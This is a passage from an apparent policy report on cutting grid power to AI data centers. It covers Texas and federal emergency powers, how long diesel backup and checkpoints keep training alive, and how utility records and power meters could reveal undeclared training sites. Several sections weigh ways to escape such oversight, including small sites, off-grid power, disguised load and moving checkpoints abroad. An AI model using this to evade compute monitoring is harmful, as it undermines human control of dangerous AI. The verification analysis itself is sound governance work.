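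Crusoe also pointed out that the act requires a co-located plant to keep its "dispatchable" capacity available to the grid. Dispatchable capacity is capacity that an operator can turn up on demand, which a wind farm can't provide. This is a fair reading of the mandatory clause, but the commission had another basis for its order. The act separately lets it impose reasonable conditions for reliability and lists load reductions by the data center as an example.

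The dispute over Load Two was mostly about double counting. Load One already had to shut down in an emergency, and that cut alone covered the wind farm's full capacity. Adding Load Two would require the companies to cut about 525 MW because they had connected to a 265.5 MW wind farm.

Suppose the farm is producing 200 MW when an emergency begins. If only Load One shuts down, Load Two uses all 200 MW and takes another 60 MW from the grid, so none of the wind power reaches other customers. If both shut down, the grid gets the full 200 MW. The commission's reasoning here is convincing when the wind is blowing. On a calm day there is no wind power to release, so the order only removes 525 MW of demand. ERCOT argued more broadly that without such a rule, a developer could pair a huge data center with a token power plant and leave most of its load outside ERCOT's control, a concern that applies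 on calm days too.

Finally, Ensign Infrastructure, which took over the co-located load from Crusoe, objected to the lack of payment. It called the rules "a massive, free ancillary service", meaning a service that grid operators normally buy to keep the system stable. Ensign has a point that some customers are paid for the same megawatt of relief that others must provide for free. But co-location gives the developer an earlier connection, and the commission treats the duty to shut down as part of what the developer owes in return.

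Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, thinks co-location in Texas now effectively requires backup power for the entire load, though he calls this an "untested assumption". This doesn't settle whether the computing would stop. A pending case about a campus that Amazon and the power company Vistra want to build beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant may show how far the commission will take its approach. The plant's output doesn't depend on the weather.

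### How much of the Texas law is working

The power to order co-located data centers off the grid is the most developed, with a final rule and two orders. ERCOT has been building software called the Large Load Curtailment Manager to send curtailment instructions. Butler, who manages resource forecasting at ERCOT, wrote that ERCOT aimed to have a basic version by June 2026 if it could get the market rules approved. That version would handle only co-located data centers.

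Campuses with large backup generators would come in a later release. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) assigned the backup order to its rulemaking on connection standards. ERCOT needs that rule, its warning threshold and working software before it can routinely issue the order.

The paid service seems further behind. It is missing from both Butler's list of ways large customers can take part in ERCOT's market and his list of future software releases. Inside Climate News reported in autumn 2025 that the commission planned to propose rules for the load-shed protocol in February 2026.

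There are no reports of ERCOT using any of the four powers on a data center. It has had few chances, since the powers mostly apply to new campuses. When Winter Storm Fern threatened Texas in January 2026, seven months after Senate Bill 6 became law, ERCOT asked the federal government for the authority to call on backup generators. Presumably, the state's version of that authority wasn't ready and wouldn't have covered most existing data centers.

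### Federal emergency orders on backup generators

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order the generation or delivery of electricity in an emergency. It applies to ERCOT, although most federal electricity regulation doesn't. On January 22, 2026, Secretary Wright told grid operators that he would issue such orders for customers' backup generators, and ERCOT received one on January 24.

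ERCOT's *Notice of U.S. Department of Energy Section 202(c) Order* (2026) says that if ERCOT had run out of market services, it would have emailed data centers identified by the Department of Energy and told them to switch to their backup generators. Other customers with at least 1 MW of backup generation could volunteer to be bound by the order. Generators serving hospitals, 911 call centers, water treatment plants, defense sites and similar facilities were exempt.

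This power came with no means of physically disconnecting a data center. ERCOT would send its instruction only to the customer, and it told utilities that they didn't have to act even if the customer ignored it. A company that ignored the instruction would presumably have risked federal penalties. Whether or not it complied, a company could still lose power if load shed followed.

The federal order went further than Senate Bill 6 in one respect. It let customers run their generators beyond the limits in their federal environmental permits, according to ERCOT's *January 24 and 25, 2026, DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026).

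The Department of Energy issued at least nine such orders in 2026, counting a renewal. PJM and Duke Energy in the Carolinas each received one on January 26 (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Orders to Deploy Backup Generation*, 2026). PJM received another in May, two around July 4, one in mid-July and its latest in October. The Southwest Power Pool's order ran from July 26 to August 3 (American Public Power Association, 2026). Each order lasted between a few days and about a week.

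The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026) reports that PJM's summer request defined large loads as sites with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. The resulting orders authorized PJM to call on backup generators as a last resort, during the highest level of emergency or just before declaring it. The companies could seek to recover their costs through federal rates, which Texas's co-located data centers can't do.

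The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026) notes that conditions during the evening peak on July 2 "nearly compelled" PJM to use this authority and call on the generators. Bisnow's *US lets grids tap data centers for power* reports that neither PJM nor ERCOT had needed them in January.

The October order shows that a shortage can occur without extreme demand. PJM expected a load of about 111,500 MW, far below the roughly 163,000 MW it had forecast for July 2. But the weather was unusually warm for the season, and PJM expected 61,591 MW of generation to be out of service (Hayek, 2026, *Energy Department Orders PJM To Dispatch Units, Backup Power Through Mid-October*). PJM's alert to power plants and transmission owners required no action from customers, according to The National's *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*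 (2026).

Strictly speaking, the 2026 backup orders are orders to generate electricity. But most backup generators aren't set up to feed the grid, so data centers usually comply by disconnecting part of the campus and running it on its own power. An order to a data center without generators would be harder to justify. The statutory section covers the generation, delivery, interchange and transmission of electricity, and doesn't mention consumption. The Secretary could argue that controlling delivery includes stopping it, but the 2026 orders didn't test that argument.

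A federal appeals court has also begun to limit the section. In September 2026, a panel in Washington struck down an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant from closing and called the law "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop", according to Hayek's article for The Epoch Times. Ordering a few days of backup generation during a heat wave, at a grid operator's request, fits that description much better than keeping an old plant open. The ruling probably leaves the data center orders safe but makes courts more likely to strike down bolder uses of the section.

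### Grid stress is the trigger

None of these powers depends on what an AI system does. If a developer lost control of a model on a mild day when Texas had plenty of power, Senate Bill 6 wouldn't let ERCOT disconnect the data center. ERCOT couldn't falsely declare a shortage either, because its own reserve figures would show that there was none. In a real shortage, the law lets ERCOT disconnect a data center without knowing whether it is training a dangerous model or processing payroll.

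Section 202(c) is worded more loosely. The Secretary's orders cite shortages of electricity and "other causes", and a government lawyer might argue that "other causes" includes an AI emergency. The argument would be weak because the section gives the Secretary tools for supplying electricity, and a court that regards it as a narrow backstop for the grid is unlikely to let the Secretary use it to stop a computation.

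## Would cutting the power stop the computing?

A grid operator with the legal authority to disconnect a data center can cut off only its grid power. Most data centers have batteries and generators for outages, and a fully equipped site can keep computing for days. At some new AI sites, however, the AI chips have no backup power and would stop at once.

### The first seconds, minutes and days

When the grid supply fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a bank of batteries, takes over within milliseconds. According to POWER Magazine, most of these systems last a few minutes, though some can last a couple of hours. They only need to power the servers until the diesel generators start. The generators then power both the servers and the cooling, without which AI chips would quickly overheat.

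After that, the fuel supply limits how long a data center can run. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, set a minimum of 12 hours of stored fuel, according to Mission Critical. POWER Magazine gives a range of one to three days before refueling, and Latitude Media's *the data center boom is a diesel generator boom* gives up to 96 hours. In July 2026 a small off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on backup diesel generators, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026).

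Standby generators have limits too. Cummins, which makes them, says the international standby rating allows at most 200 hours of running a year, at an average of no more than 70 percent of full power over any 24 hours. A site that needs 100 MW around the clock would therefore need about 143 MW of standby generators, and it would use up its yearly hours in a little over eight days. The generators could keep running after that, but outside their rating. Generators with the more expensive prime rating can run continuously at the same average load.

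### Diesel for a 100 MW site

A gallon of diesel holds about 38 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns somewhat less than 40 percent of that into electricity. Assume that it gets 14 kilowatt-hours from each gallon. A site that draws 100 MW all day then burns:

100,000 kW × 24 hours ÷ 14 kWh per gallon = about 171,000 gallons a day

If the site has 500,000 gallons of fuel in its tanks, it can run for about 70 hours. Running for 12 hours would take 86,000 gallons, and 96 hours would take 686,000.

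To run for longer, the site needs diesel deliveries. If a tanker truck carries 7,500 gallons, the site needs 23 truckloads a day, or about one an hour. A 500 MW campus would need one every 13 minutes. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* calls refueling a site that large during an outage nearly impossible. The company sells gas generators that compete with diesel, so it benefits from this claim, but the number of trucks makes it plausible.

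Enchanted Rock is referring to storms, when roads may close and hospitals also need fuel. If a grid operator disconnected one campus on an ordinary day, the roads would be open and fuel suppliers would be working normally. A 100 MW site could probably keep running for weeks if its air permit allowed it, so a government that wanted to stop the computing would also have to block fuel deliveries.

The price of diesel probably wouldn't make an AI company switch off, especially if it was racing its competitors. Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (April 2026) reported that conflict in the Middle East had raised American diesel prices by up to 40 percent. At an assumed $5 a gallon, the 100 MW site would spend about $860,000 a day on fuel, compared with $120,000 for grid electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour. But at the chip prices assumed for AEP Ohio's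 tariff, the chips in a 100 MW site lose about $900,000 in value each day whether or not they are running.

### AI sites with less backup

Some developers have decided that AI chips don't need this much protection. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a Fairwater data center near Atlanta that has no on-site generation or UPS for its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the AI computing. Microsoft chose a site with a very reliable grid supply, which it expects to be available 99.99 percent of the time, or all but about 53 minutes a year. Leaving out the backup saved money and let Microsoft open the site sooner.

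Uptime Institute has noticed a similar shift among some designers, who accept less resilience in exchange for speed and lower cost. It cites Verrus, a Google spin-off whose designs rely on software and batteries instead of generators.

Cutting power to two campuses of the same size could therefore have very different results. The Atlanta GPUs would stop immediately, while a campus with full diesel backup might keep computing without interruption. In Texas, ERCOT can partly distinguish the two kinds of campus because large customers must disclose their backup generators.

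### What a training run loses

A sudden power cut doesn't destroy a model in training. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state from which the run can resume, so the developer loses only the work done since the last checkpoint.

Developers save checkpoints often because hardware fails frequently. Meta reported 419 failures while it trained its Llama 3 405B model on about 16,000 GPUs. *Checkmate* (2025) calculates that with a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each failure would waste an average of 4,096 GPU-hours, or 15 minutes of work for each GPU. On a cluster of 504 GPUs, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measured an average loss of 0.98 hours across 23 abnormal stops, with checkpoints about 2.2 hours apart in the later stage of training.

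Saving more often reduces this loss but takes time away from training. A standard formula gives the best interval between checkpoints:

best interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

The 504-GPU cluster failed every 56.2 hours on average. If saving took two minutes, the best interval between saves would be about 1.9 hours. A larger cluster fails more often, so its developer should save more often and would therefore lose less work in a power cut.

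*Battery-Assisted Operation of Hyperscale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage Interconnection Practices* (2026) argues that operators can safely interrupt AI training only at checkpoints, which is true if "safely" means without losing any work. With a few minutes' warning, a developer could save the run before the shutdown and lose almost no work. Separately, Crusoe has told Texas regulators that a fast shutdown can break hardware. If that is right, repairs could take much longer than repeating the lost work.

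A campus without backup, then, mainly loses the time it spends waiting for power to return. The developer may avoid this wait by copying the checkpoint to another data center with enough suitable chips and continuing there. Microsoft has built a dedicated network between its AI sites to move work among them. A company with only one large campus would struggle to find another site for a frontier run. Inference is easier to move, since a finished model can run on far fewer chips and a company may already have copies at several sites.

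### Why a sudden disconnection endangers the grid

When a large data center disconnects from the grid, power plants suddenly produce more power than customers are using. The grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 cycles a second, and voltage rises because less power is flowing through the lines. If either rises too far, it can damage equipment or cause further disconnections.

The best-documented case began at about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, when a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. NERC's *Incident Review* reports that automatic equipment kept trying to put the line back into service, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, and about 1,500 MW of data center load switched to backup power. The data centers' own controls, rather than utility equipment, disconnected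 all of that load from the grid.

Most of the lost load, about 1,260 MW, dropped off at the third attempt to restore the line. Many data centers had a control that counts voltage dips and typically switches the site to backup power after three in a minute. The site then stays on backup until someone reconnects it by hand, so this load was off the grid for hours. Frequency rose to only 60.047 cycles a second, which NERC considered harmless. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators had to bring it down.

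A similar loss followed in February 2025, and then a much larger one on July 22, 2026. PJM reports that a line failure in Northern Virginia caused 2,970 MW of data centers to switch to backup power. The drop in load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to switch. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. PJM turned down power plants and had the system back within its limits in nine minutes.

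These events are also good evidence that data centers can keep computing after they lose grid power. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that such a transfer to backup power is "a clean success" from inside the building, because the servers keep running without interruption. But AI campuses that have cut back on backup power would be less able to keep computing.

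A grid operator that wants to disconnect a campus can avoid most of the danger by reducing the campus's draw in steps and turning down power plants at the same time. At the Southwest Power Pool's normal limit of 20 MW a minute, a 1 GW campus would take 50 minutes to reach zero. In a power shortage, the operator can move faster because it wants demand to fall. Cutting off several gigawatts at once when the grid is running normally, with no warning to the grid operator, would be reckless.

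### NERC's alerts and standards

In September 2025, NERC sent the power industry a Level 2 alert, which contains recommendations. The replies showed that most grid companies lacked adequate procedures for data centers, so on May 4, 2026, NERC issued a stronger Level 3 alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026). Grid companies had to report by August 3 on what they were doing about its seven "essential actions", but they face no penalty for not taking those actions.

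In the alert, NERC tells grid companies to install fault recorders, set up direct communication with data centers, and study what happens if many of them disconnect together. It also asks planners to find out what each facility will be used for, listing AI training, inference and cryptocurrency mining as separate uses. A change from mining to AI training should prompt a new review. NERC wants this information because different uses may need different electrical models, but grid bodies rarely ask about the computing itself.

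Binding rules are being developed. In November, NERC sent FERC the standards in response to an order that FERC had issued on July 16, 2026, six days before the largest event. The drafts that NERC (2026) released for comment cover connection studies and modeling data, operational data and communications, and the coordination of protective equipment. They passed their final ballot in October, according to *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (Patel, 2026). PJM expects minimum requirements for staying connected through a disturbance to follow in 2027.

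Such requirements have been in effect in Texas since August 1, 2026. PJM (2026) proposes that its own version take effect on January 16, 2027, and that existing sites get at least a year to comply. None of these rules reduces a site's ability to run on diesel if an operator deliberately disconnects it.

### When China and Kazakhstan cut off bitcoin miners

Cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent for a government cutting the power to a large computing industry. The bitcoin network's total computing power is public, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance has estimated each country's share from miners' IP addresses.

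In May and June 2021 Chinese authorities ordered Bitcoin mines to close, and in Sichuan they told power companies to stop supplying them. The Cambridge group's estimate of China's share of the network's computing power fell from 44 percent in May to zero in July. The network's total computing power fell by 38 percent in June, so most of the machines in China had stopped.

The effect on the network didn't last. Miners shipped machines abroad, and by the end of August the United States had about 35 percent of the network's computing power. By the end of the year the network had recovered to roughly its earlier size. China's share was back at about 22 percent in September. The Cambridge group thought many miners had continued in secret, using off-grid electricity, small scattered sites and foreign internet addresses, and that the zero recorded for July therefore understated China's share.

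Kazakhstan took in many of the Chinese machines and had about 18 percent of the network by August 2021. It then ran short of electricity. The national grid operator rationed miners' supply in the autumn and cut them off completely in late January 2022. Kazakhstan's share for that month was about 13 percent, but this is weak evidence of the cut's effect because the cut covered only the last week of January, an internet shutdown had already interrupted mining early in the month, and mining was growing elsewhere.

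AI hardware is much harder to relocate than bitcoin mining machines. A mining machine can work alone in a warehouse with cheap power and a basic internet connection. Microsoft's Fairwater racks draw about 140 kW each, need liquid cooling and connect to every other GPU in the building. A developer that had to move them would need another suitable data center, which could take years to build. A 500 MW campus would also be harder to hide than a few hundred mining machines.

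But AI work is easier to move than mining was. A developer could send a checkpoint to chips already running in another country within hours or days, while Chinese miners had to ship their machines. AI campuses are also more likely to have generators, because their computing earns enough to justify the expense. A national cut-off would therefore leave a lot of AI hardware idle once the generators ran out of fuel, but it might not stop a company that also had large data centers abroad.

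### How long the cut has to last

The effect of a cut depends mostly on its length and on the site's backup:

| Length of the cut | Campus with full diesel backup | Campus with no backup for its AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes | Computing continues | Training stops and repeats the work since the last checkpoint |
| One day | Computing continues, at about 171,000 gallons of diesel per 100 MW | Training loses a day, unless it moves elsewhere |
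| One week | Computing continues only if trucks bring more fuel | Training loses a week, unless it moves elsewhere |
| Several months | The owner needs a permanent source of power on site | The chips sit idle while newer ones overtake them |

A short power cut therefore works best against campuses that saved money on backup. A long one can delay almost any developer and make its computing much more expensive, especially at the largest sites, where refueling is hardest.

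To end a particular training run, a government would also have to stop fuel deliveries and keep the developer from resuming at another site. The developer would still have the saved model. An order to delete it or stop using it would have to come from some other law, because a utility doesn't control a company's files.

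## Can utility records reveal an undeclared AI data center?

A government can cut off power only to the data centers it knows about. Several proposed international agreements would limit the computing anyone may use to train an AI model and have inspectors monitor the large computing sites that countries declare. Someone would also have to look for undeclared sites. If an undeclared site buys its power from the grid, the local utility already meters its use.

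Utility records can identify every large customer that runs day and night, but they are much worse at showing which of those customers are running AI chips. For sites well below 10 MW, the list of customers becomes too long to check.

### What billing data shows

A large customer's monthly bill usually gives both the energy it used and its highest demand. Together they give the load factor, which measures how steadily the customer draws power:

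load factor = energy used ÷ (peak demand × hours in the month)

Suppose a data center and an office complex both peak at 10 MW in a 30-day month. Their monthly bills are enough to tell them apart by load factor. If the data center uses 6,800 MWh, its load factor is 6,800 MWh ÷ (10 MW × 720 hours), or 94 percent. The offices empty at night and on weekends, so they might use 3,000 MWh, a load factor of 42 percent.

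Meter readings taken every 15 minutes also show how power use varies through the day. They show when a flat 10 MW load first appeared at a former warehouse, which is more suspicious than a flat load that has been there for thirty years. But each reading averages use over 900 seconds, which is too long to show the one-second rhythm of a training run. Detecting that rhythm requires a much faster meter at a site already under suspicion.

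Many customers besides AI data centers have flat loads. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, buildings with heavy refrigeration and factories that run nonstop. A flat load is therefore evidence that a customer runs equipment around the clock, but it doesn't show what the equipment does.

### Proposals to search electricity data

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) relies mainly on tracking chips. Its plan depends on a directory of who owns AI chips and on inspections of the places that house them, so chipmakers, owners and host governments would have to cooperate. Looking for data centers by other signals is only a second layer of defense.

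*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that one country could monitor another's electricity grid without permission, either by obtaining grid data through espionage or by using devices that measure grid activity. The monitoring country would then estimate how much computing a site does from its energy use.

Converting power use into a number of chips gives only a rough estimate. At 1,500 watts per H100, the figure for xAI's Memphis site, a steady 10 MW would run about 6,700 H100s. At Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 1,000 watts, it would run 10,000. If the chips were B200s, which do 62 percent more computing per watt, the 1,000-watt estimate would rise to the equivalent of 16,200 H100s. The highest estimate is 2.4 times the lowest, even if every chip in the building is an AI chip. Wasil and colleagues expect such coarse measurements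 to catch only large violations.

Economists have used energy data to check official claims before, comparing China's reported growth with its energy consumption to argue that officials exaggerated the growth. That comparison uses national totals, in which a single 10 MW site would be too small to detect, so finding one requires records for individual customers.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) propose monitoring off-grid power generation as well as the grid. They estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A determined state might therefore be able to power a large site in secret.

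Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include power monitoring as a way to find hidden sites. One is a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The five do not include *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), which proposes looking for hidden sites with satellite and aerial images, documents from data center suppliers, and inspections.

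Wasil and colleagues class energy monitoring as something a country can do alone, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten think it needs the utility's cooperation. They have different kinds of data in mind. A spy or a sensor might pick up activity on part of a grid, but a systematic search needs the utility's customer accounts. A government can ask its own utilities for these if a statute allows it. To search abroad, it would have to trust records supplied by the country it suspects, and that country could leave a site out.

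### How small a site matters?

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory examine how small a site must be to escape each detection method. They consider sites of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, which they assume draw about 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW.

Whether such sites matter depends on the limit that an agreement sets. Koopmanschap and Barten list the strict limits in four proposals, measured in the total number of calculations used to train a model. One proposal sets the limit at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. (Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10²⁵.) Assume that each H100 does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, about 40 percent of its peak. A hidden site would then reach the limits after:

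| Site | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1 MW | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 kW | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

To break the 10²⁷ limit within a year, a developer would need about 80,000 H100s and at least 80 MW. Utility records should be very useful for finding a site that large, since few customers use so much power. But a site that draws no more power than a large supermarket could break a limit of 10²⁴. Koopmanschap and Barten expect limits to fall over time, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model.

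### 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW

A utility can easily see a 10 MW flat load, but it can't tell from the size alone that the customer is running AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which they think is probably too low. They also cite the EIA's count of 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses can also have loads this large.

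A 10 MW data center is recognizable mostly by its cooling. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the building may cover only about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building in a satellite image is therefore unusual. If the same address also has a steady 10 MW load, the two clues together make a much stronger case for an inspection than either would alone.

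The second clue is weaker at 1 MW because air-cooled chillers are enough for a site this size, and hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices use them too. Many of those buildings also draw power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten have no direct count of data centers above 1 MW, so they place the worldwide number between 1,325 and 30,000, the upper ends of the estimates for sites above 10 MW and above 100 kW, respectively.

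A 100 kW site fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. The number of U.S. customers with similar loads is surely large, but smaller than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest when they write that the site's load would blend in with those of millions of mid-size commercial customers. If two million customers each drew 100 kW around the clock, they would use about 1,750 terawatt-hours a year. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), a Harvard-led study, estimates that 403 large data centers use 68 to 99 terawatt-hours, or 1.5 to 2.2 percent of American consumption, which implies a national total of about 4,500 terawatt-hours. The two million customers would account for 39 percent of that total, so most of the millions must draw far less than 100 kW on average.

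Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence for a 10 MW cutoff is thin. It comes from one open-source project that trained software to recognize data centers in satellite images. In its test, the software found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller sites, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show where between 3.2 and 10 MW the method starts to fail. An intelligence agency may also be able to detect smaller sites than this project could.

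They also assume at first that nobody is trying to hide. When they allow for concealment, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. An owner could disguise the load or generate power off the grid, which may leave no utility record to search. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles.

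### How many customers would inspectors have to visit?

Suppose the American government asks every utility for its customers with flat loads, and exactly one customer of each size is a hidden AI site. The number of look-alikes has to be a guess. Assume that flat loads of around 10 MW use 4 percent of the country's electricity, and that those of around 1 MW and 100 kW use 4 percent each as well. A customer that draws 10 MW all year uses 0.0876 terawatt-hours, so the number of customers at that size is:

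4 percent × 4,500 ÷ 0.0876 = about 2,000

There would be ten times as many at 1 MW and a hundred times as many at 100 kW.

Analysts then check each customer against satellite images, building permits and business records. Assume this check flags 90 percent of hidden AI sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary customers. Ten teams of inspectors each visit one flagged customer a day.

| Size of load | Flat-load customers | Ordinary customers flagged | Chance that a flagged customer is the hidden site | Time to visit them all |
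|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 2,000 | 100 | 1 in 112 | 10 working days |
| 1 MW | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 100 working days |
| 100 kW | 200,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 4 years |

Even at 10 MW, a flagged customer is almost certainly not an undeclared AI data center. The search is still worthwhile because a government can visit a hundred sites in two weeks and has a 90 percent chance of finding the undeclared one. The utility can shorten the list further by removing customers it knows are paper mills or hospitals. Bitcoin mines are harder to rule out, since their owners can switch to AI and already have the power supply.

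At 100 kW, the search is hopeless without a tip-off, and even the table's figures are too optimistic. The 5 percent error rate holds only if satellite images are as useful for a shipping container as for a building with cooling towers. If the check cleared only half of the ordinary customers, inspectors would have to make 100,000 visits, which would take 40 years.

An international search would be slower. The New START nuclear treaty, which Wasil and colleagues offer as a precedent, allowed 18 inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors would need more than five years to visit the hundred flagged 10 MW sites.

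The odds improve if there is more than one hidden site. If ten of the 2,000 customers at 10 MW were hidden AI sites, about one in 12 flagged customers would be a hidden AI site. Chip sales give a rough limit on how many such sites could exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of them traced to the company that owns them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they could fill a hundred hidden 10 MW sites worldwide. Many of these chips probably belong to ordinary companies that nobody has identified yet.

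Tracking every new chip to a monitored site would also mean that inspectors needed to search for hidden sites only once, when an agreement began. Utility records would suit a one-time search well, since a government could spend months on a single list instead of starting again each year.

### Searching power plants' records for Google's training runs

An outsider without customer records could try public data on power plants instead. Choi (2026), in *The Hidden Environmental Footprints of Large-Scale AI Training*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, tested whether coal and gas plants near two Google data centers ran harder while Google was training AI models. The thesis is about emissions, but it also tests whether outsiders can detect a training run from its effect on the grid.

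Google doesn't publish the power use of either site or say exactly when it trained there, so Choi had to infer both the places and the dates. He presumes that Google trained GLaM and PaLM in Mayes County, Oklahoma, from November 2021 to February 2022. PaLM used 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips, and in May 2022 Google announced a cluster of about 9,000 of these chips in Oklahoma. Choi infers from company statements, press reports and high water use that Google trained Gemini 1.0 at Council Bluffs, Iowa, mainly from May to August 2023.

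He then looked for power plants that were electrically close to each data center. When a transmission line is full, electricity prices change at the points on the grid that the line affects. If these price changes tend to happen together at a plant and in the data center's part of the grid, the two probably depend on the same lines. Choi compared the close plants with a mix of distant ones, weighted so that the two groups had followed the same path before the presumed training began. He attributed any later gap to training.

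Coal plants near both sites ran harder. In Oklahoma, carbon dioxide emissions at two plants rose by about 114,000 to 151,000 tons per plant in three of the four months. In Iowa, three plants each emitted about 105,000 tons more in June 2023 and 160,000 tons more in July, though these results passed only a looser statistical test. Gas plants showed no consistent increase.

The increases are far too large for the training runs to have caused them. The two Oklahoma plants together emitted about 302,000 extra tons in November 2021. A coal plant emits roughly one ton per megawatt-hour, so they generated about 302,000 extra megawatt-hours, an average of 420 MW over the month. At 1,500 watts per chip, a high estimate for a TPU v4, PaLM's 6,144 chips would have drawn 9 MW, and the whole 9,000-chip cluster less than 14 MW. Something else, such as an outage at another power plant, probably caused most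 of the increase.

The timing evidence is also weak. Choi thinks GLaM and PaLM training overlapped in December 2021, so the effect on emissions should be clearest that month. December stands out when he measures proportional changes in emissions, but it is missing from his list of significant increases in tons. For Iowa, he cites evidence that Gemini was in training from January 2023 but counts January to April as the period before training.

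Even a better version of this method wouldn't find an undeclared site, because it starts with a suspected place and date. Without those, a search would have to test every part of the grid in every month. At the usual 5 percent significance level, 1,000 tests where nothing had happened would produce about 50 false alarms. Each alarm would point to a group of power plants, and investigators would still need the utility's customer records to find the building.

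## Can a power meter show that a model is being trained?

Inspectors who have located an AI data center still have to find out what its chips are doing. An international agreement might let a site answer users' questions but forbid it to train new models, and the monthly electricity bills for the two activities could look the same. However, training a large model makes a data center's power draw rise and fall regularly, about once a second, which answering questions usually doesn't do. Inspectors with a fast enough meter should therefore be able to tell the two apart, although most of the evidence for this comes from simulations and tests on single chips.

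### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, thousands of GPUs each process a share of the data and calculate how the model should change. They must combine their results before any of them can start the next batch, so they all wait for the slowest one. They draw close to full power while calculating and less while exchanging results and waiting. Each round of calculating and exchanging results is called an iteration.

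The GPUs on a training campus keep to the same schedule, so their power swings add up. *From Barrier to Bridge*, by Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026), contrasts this with a heat wave, when millions of air conditioners run hard but switch on and off at different times, so their total demand stays smooth.

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, describe each iteration with a simple two-phase model:

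- In the compute phase, which takes 55 to 80 percent of the iteration, the run draws its full power.
- In the communication phase, which takes the rest, it draws about 30 percent less.

A training iteration lasts between two-thirds of a second and two seconds. If an iteration takes one second, and the training run draws 100 MW for the first 0.7 seconds and 70 MW for the other 0.3, its power swings by 30 MW every second around an average of 91 MW. The full model adds random variation to the length and power level of each phase.

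Other researchers describe the cycle differently. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes that GPUs fall almost to idle between compute phases, so the power draw of 100,000 H100s would swing by 66.7 MW. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a brief power spike during the exchange instead of a dip. The disagreement matters little for detecting training as long as the pattern repeats.

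The length of the cycle matters more. The *Pre-Dispatch* paper cites measurements of H100 training in which the power swings repeated at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. About once a second is typical, but some large runs cycle much more slowly.

Inference has no such schedule. A server that answers users adds new requests to its batch and drops finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing and no single frequency stands out. The servers also work independently, so their power fluctuations partly cancel. If 100 independent servers fluctuate by the same amount, their combined fluctuation is about ten times that of one server, while for 100 synchronized GPUs it is a hundred times that of one GPU.

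Some evidence of the training rhythm comes from real grids. Ko and Zhu cite reports from grid monitors that link AI data centers to oscillations at about one cycle per second.

### Why an ordinary meter misses it

A meter doesn't record power at an instant. It records the average over some period, and averaging flattens anything that changes faster than that period. The fraction of a regular swing that survives is:

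surviving fraction = | sin(π × f × τ) ÷ (π × f × τ) |

Here f is the number of cycles per second and τ is the averaging period in seconds. For a rhythm of one cycle per second:

| Averaging period | Surviving fraction of the swing |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 98% |
| 0.5 seconds | 64% |
| 1 second | 0% |
| 15 minutes | 0% |

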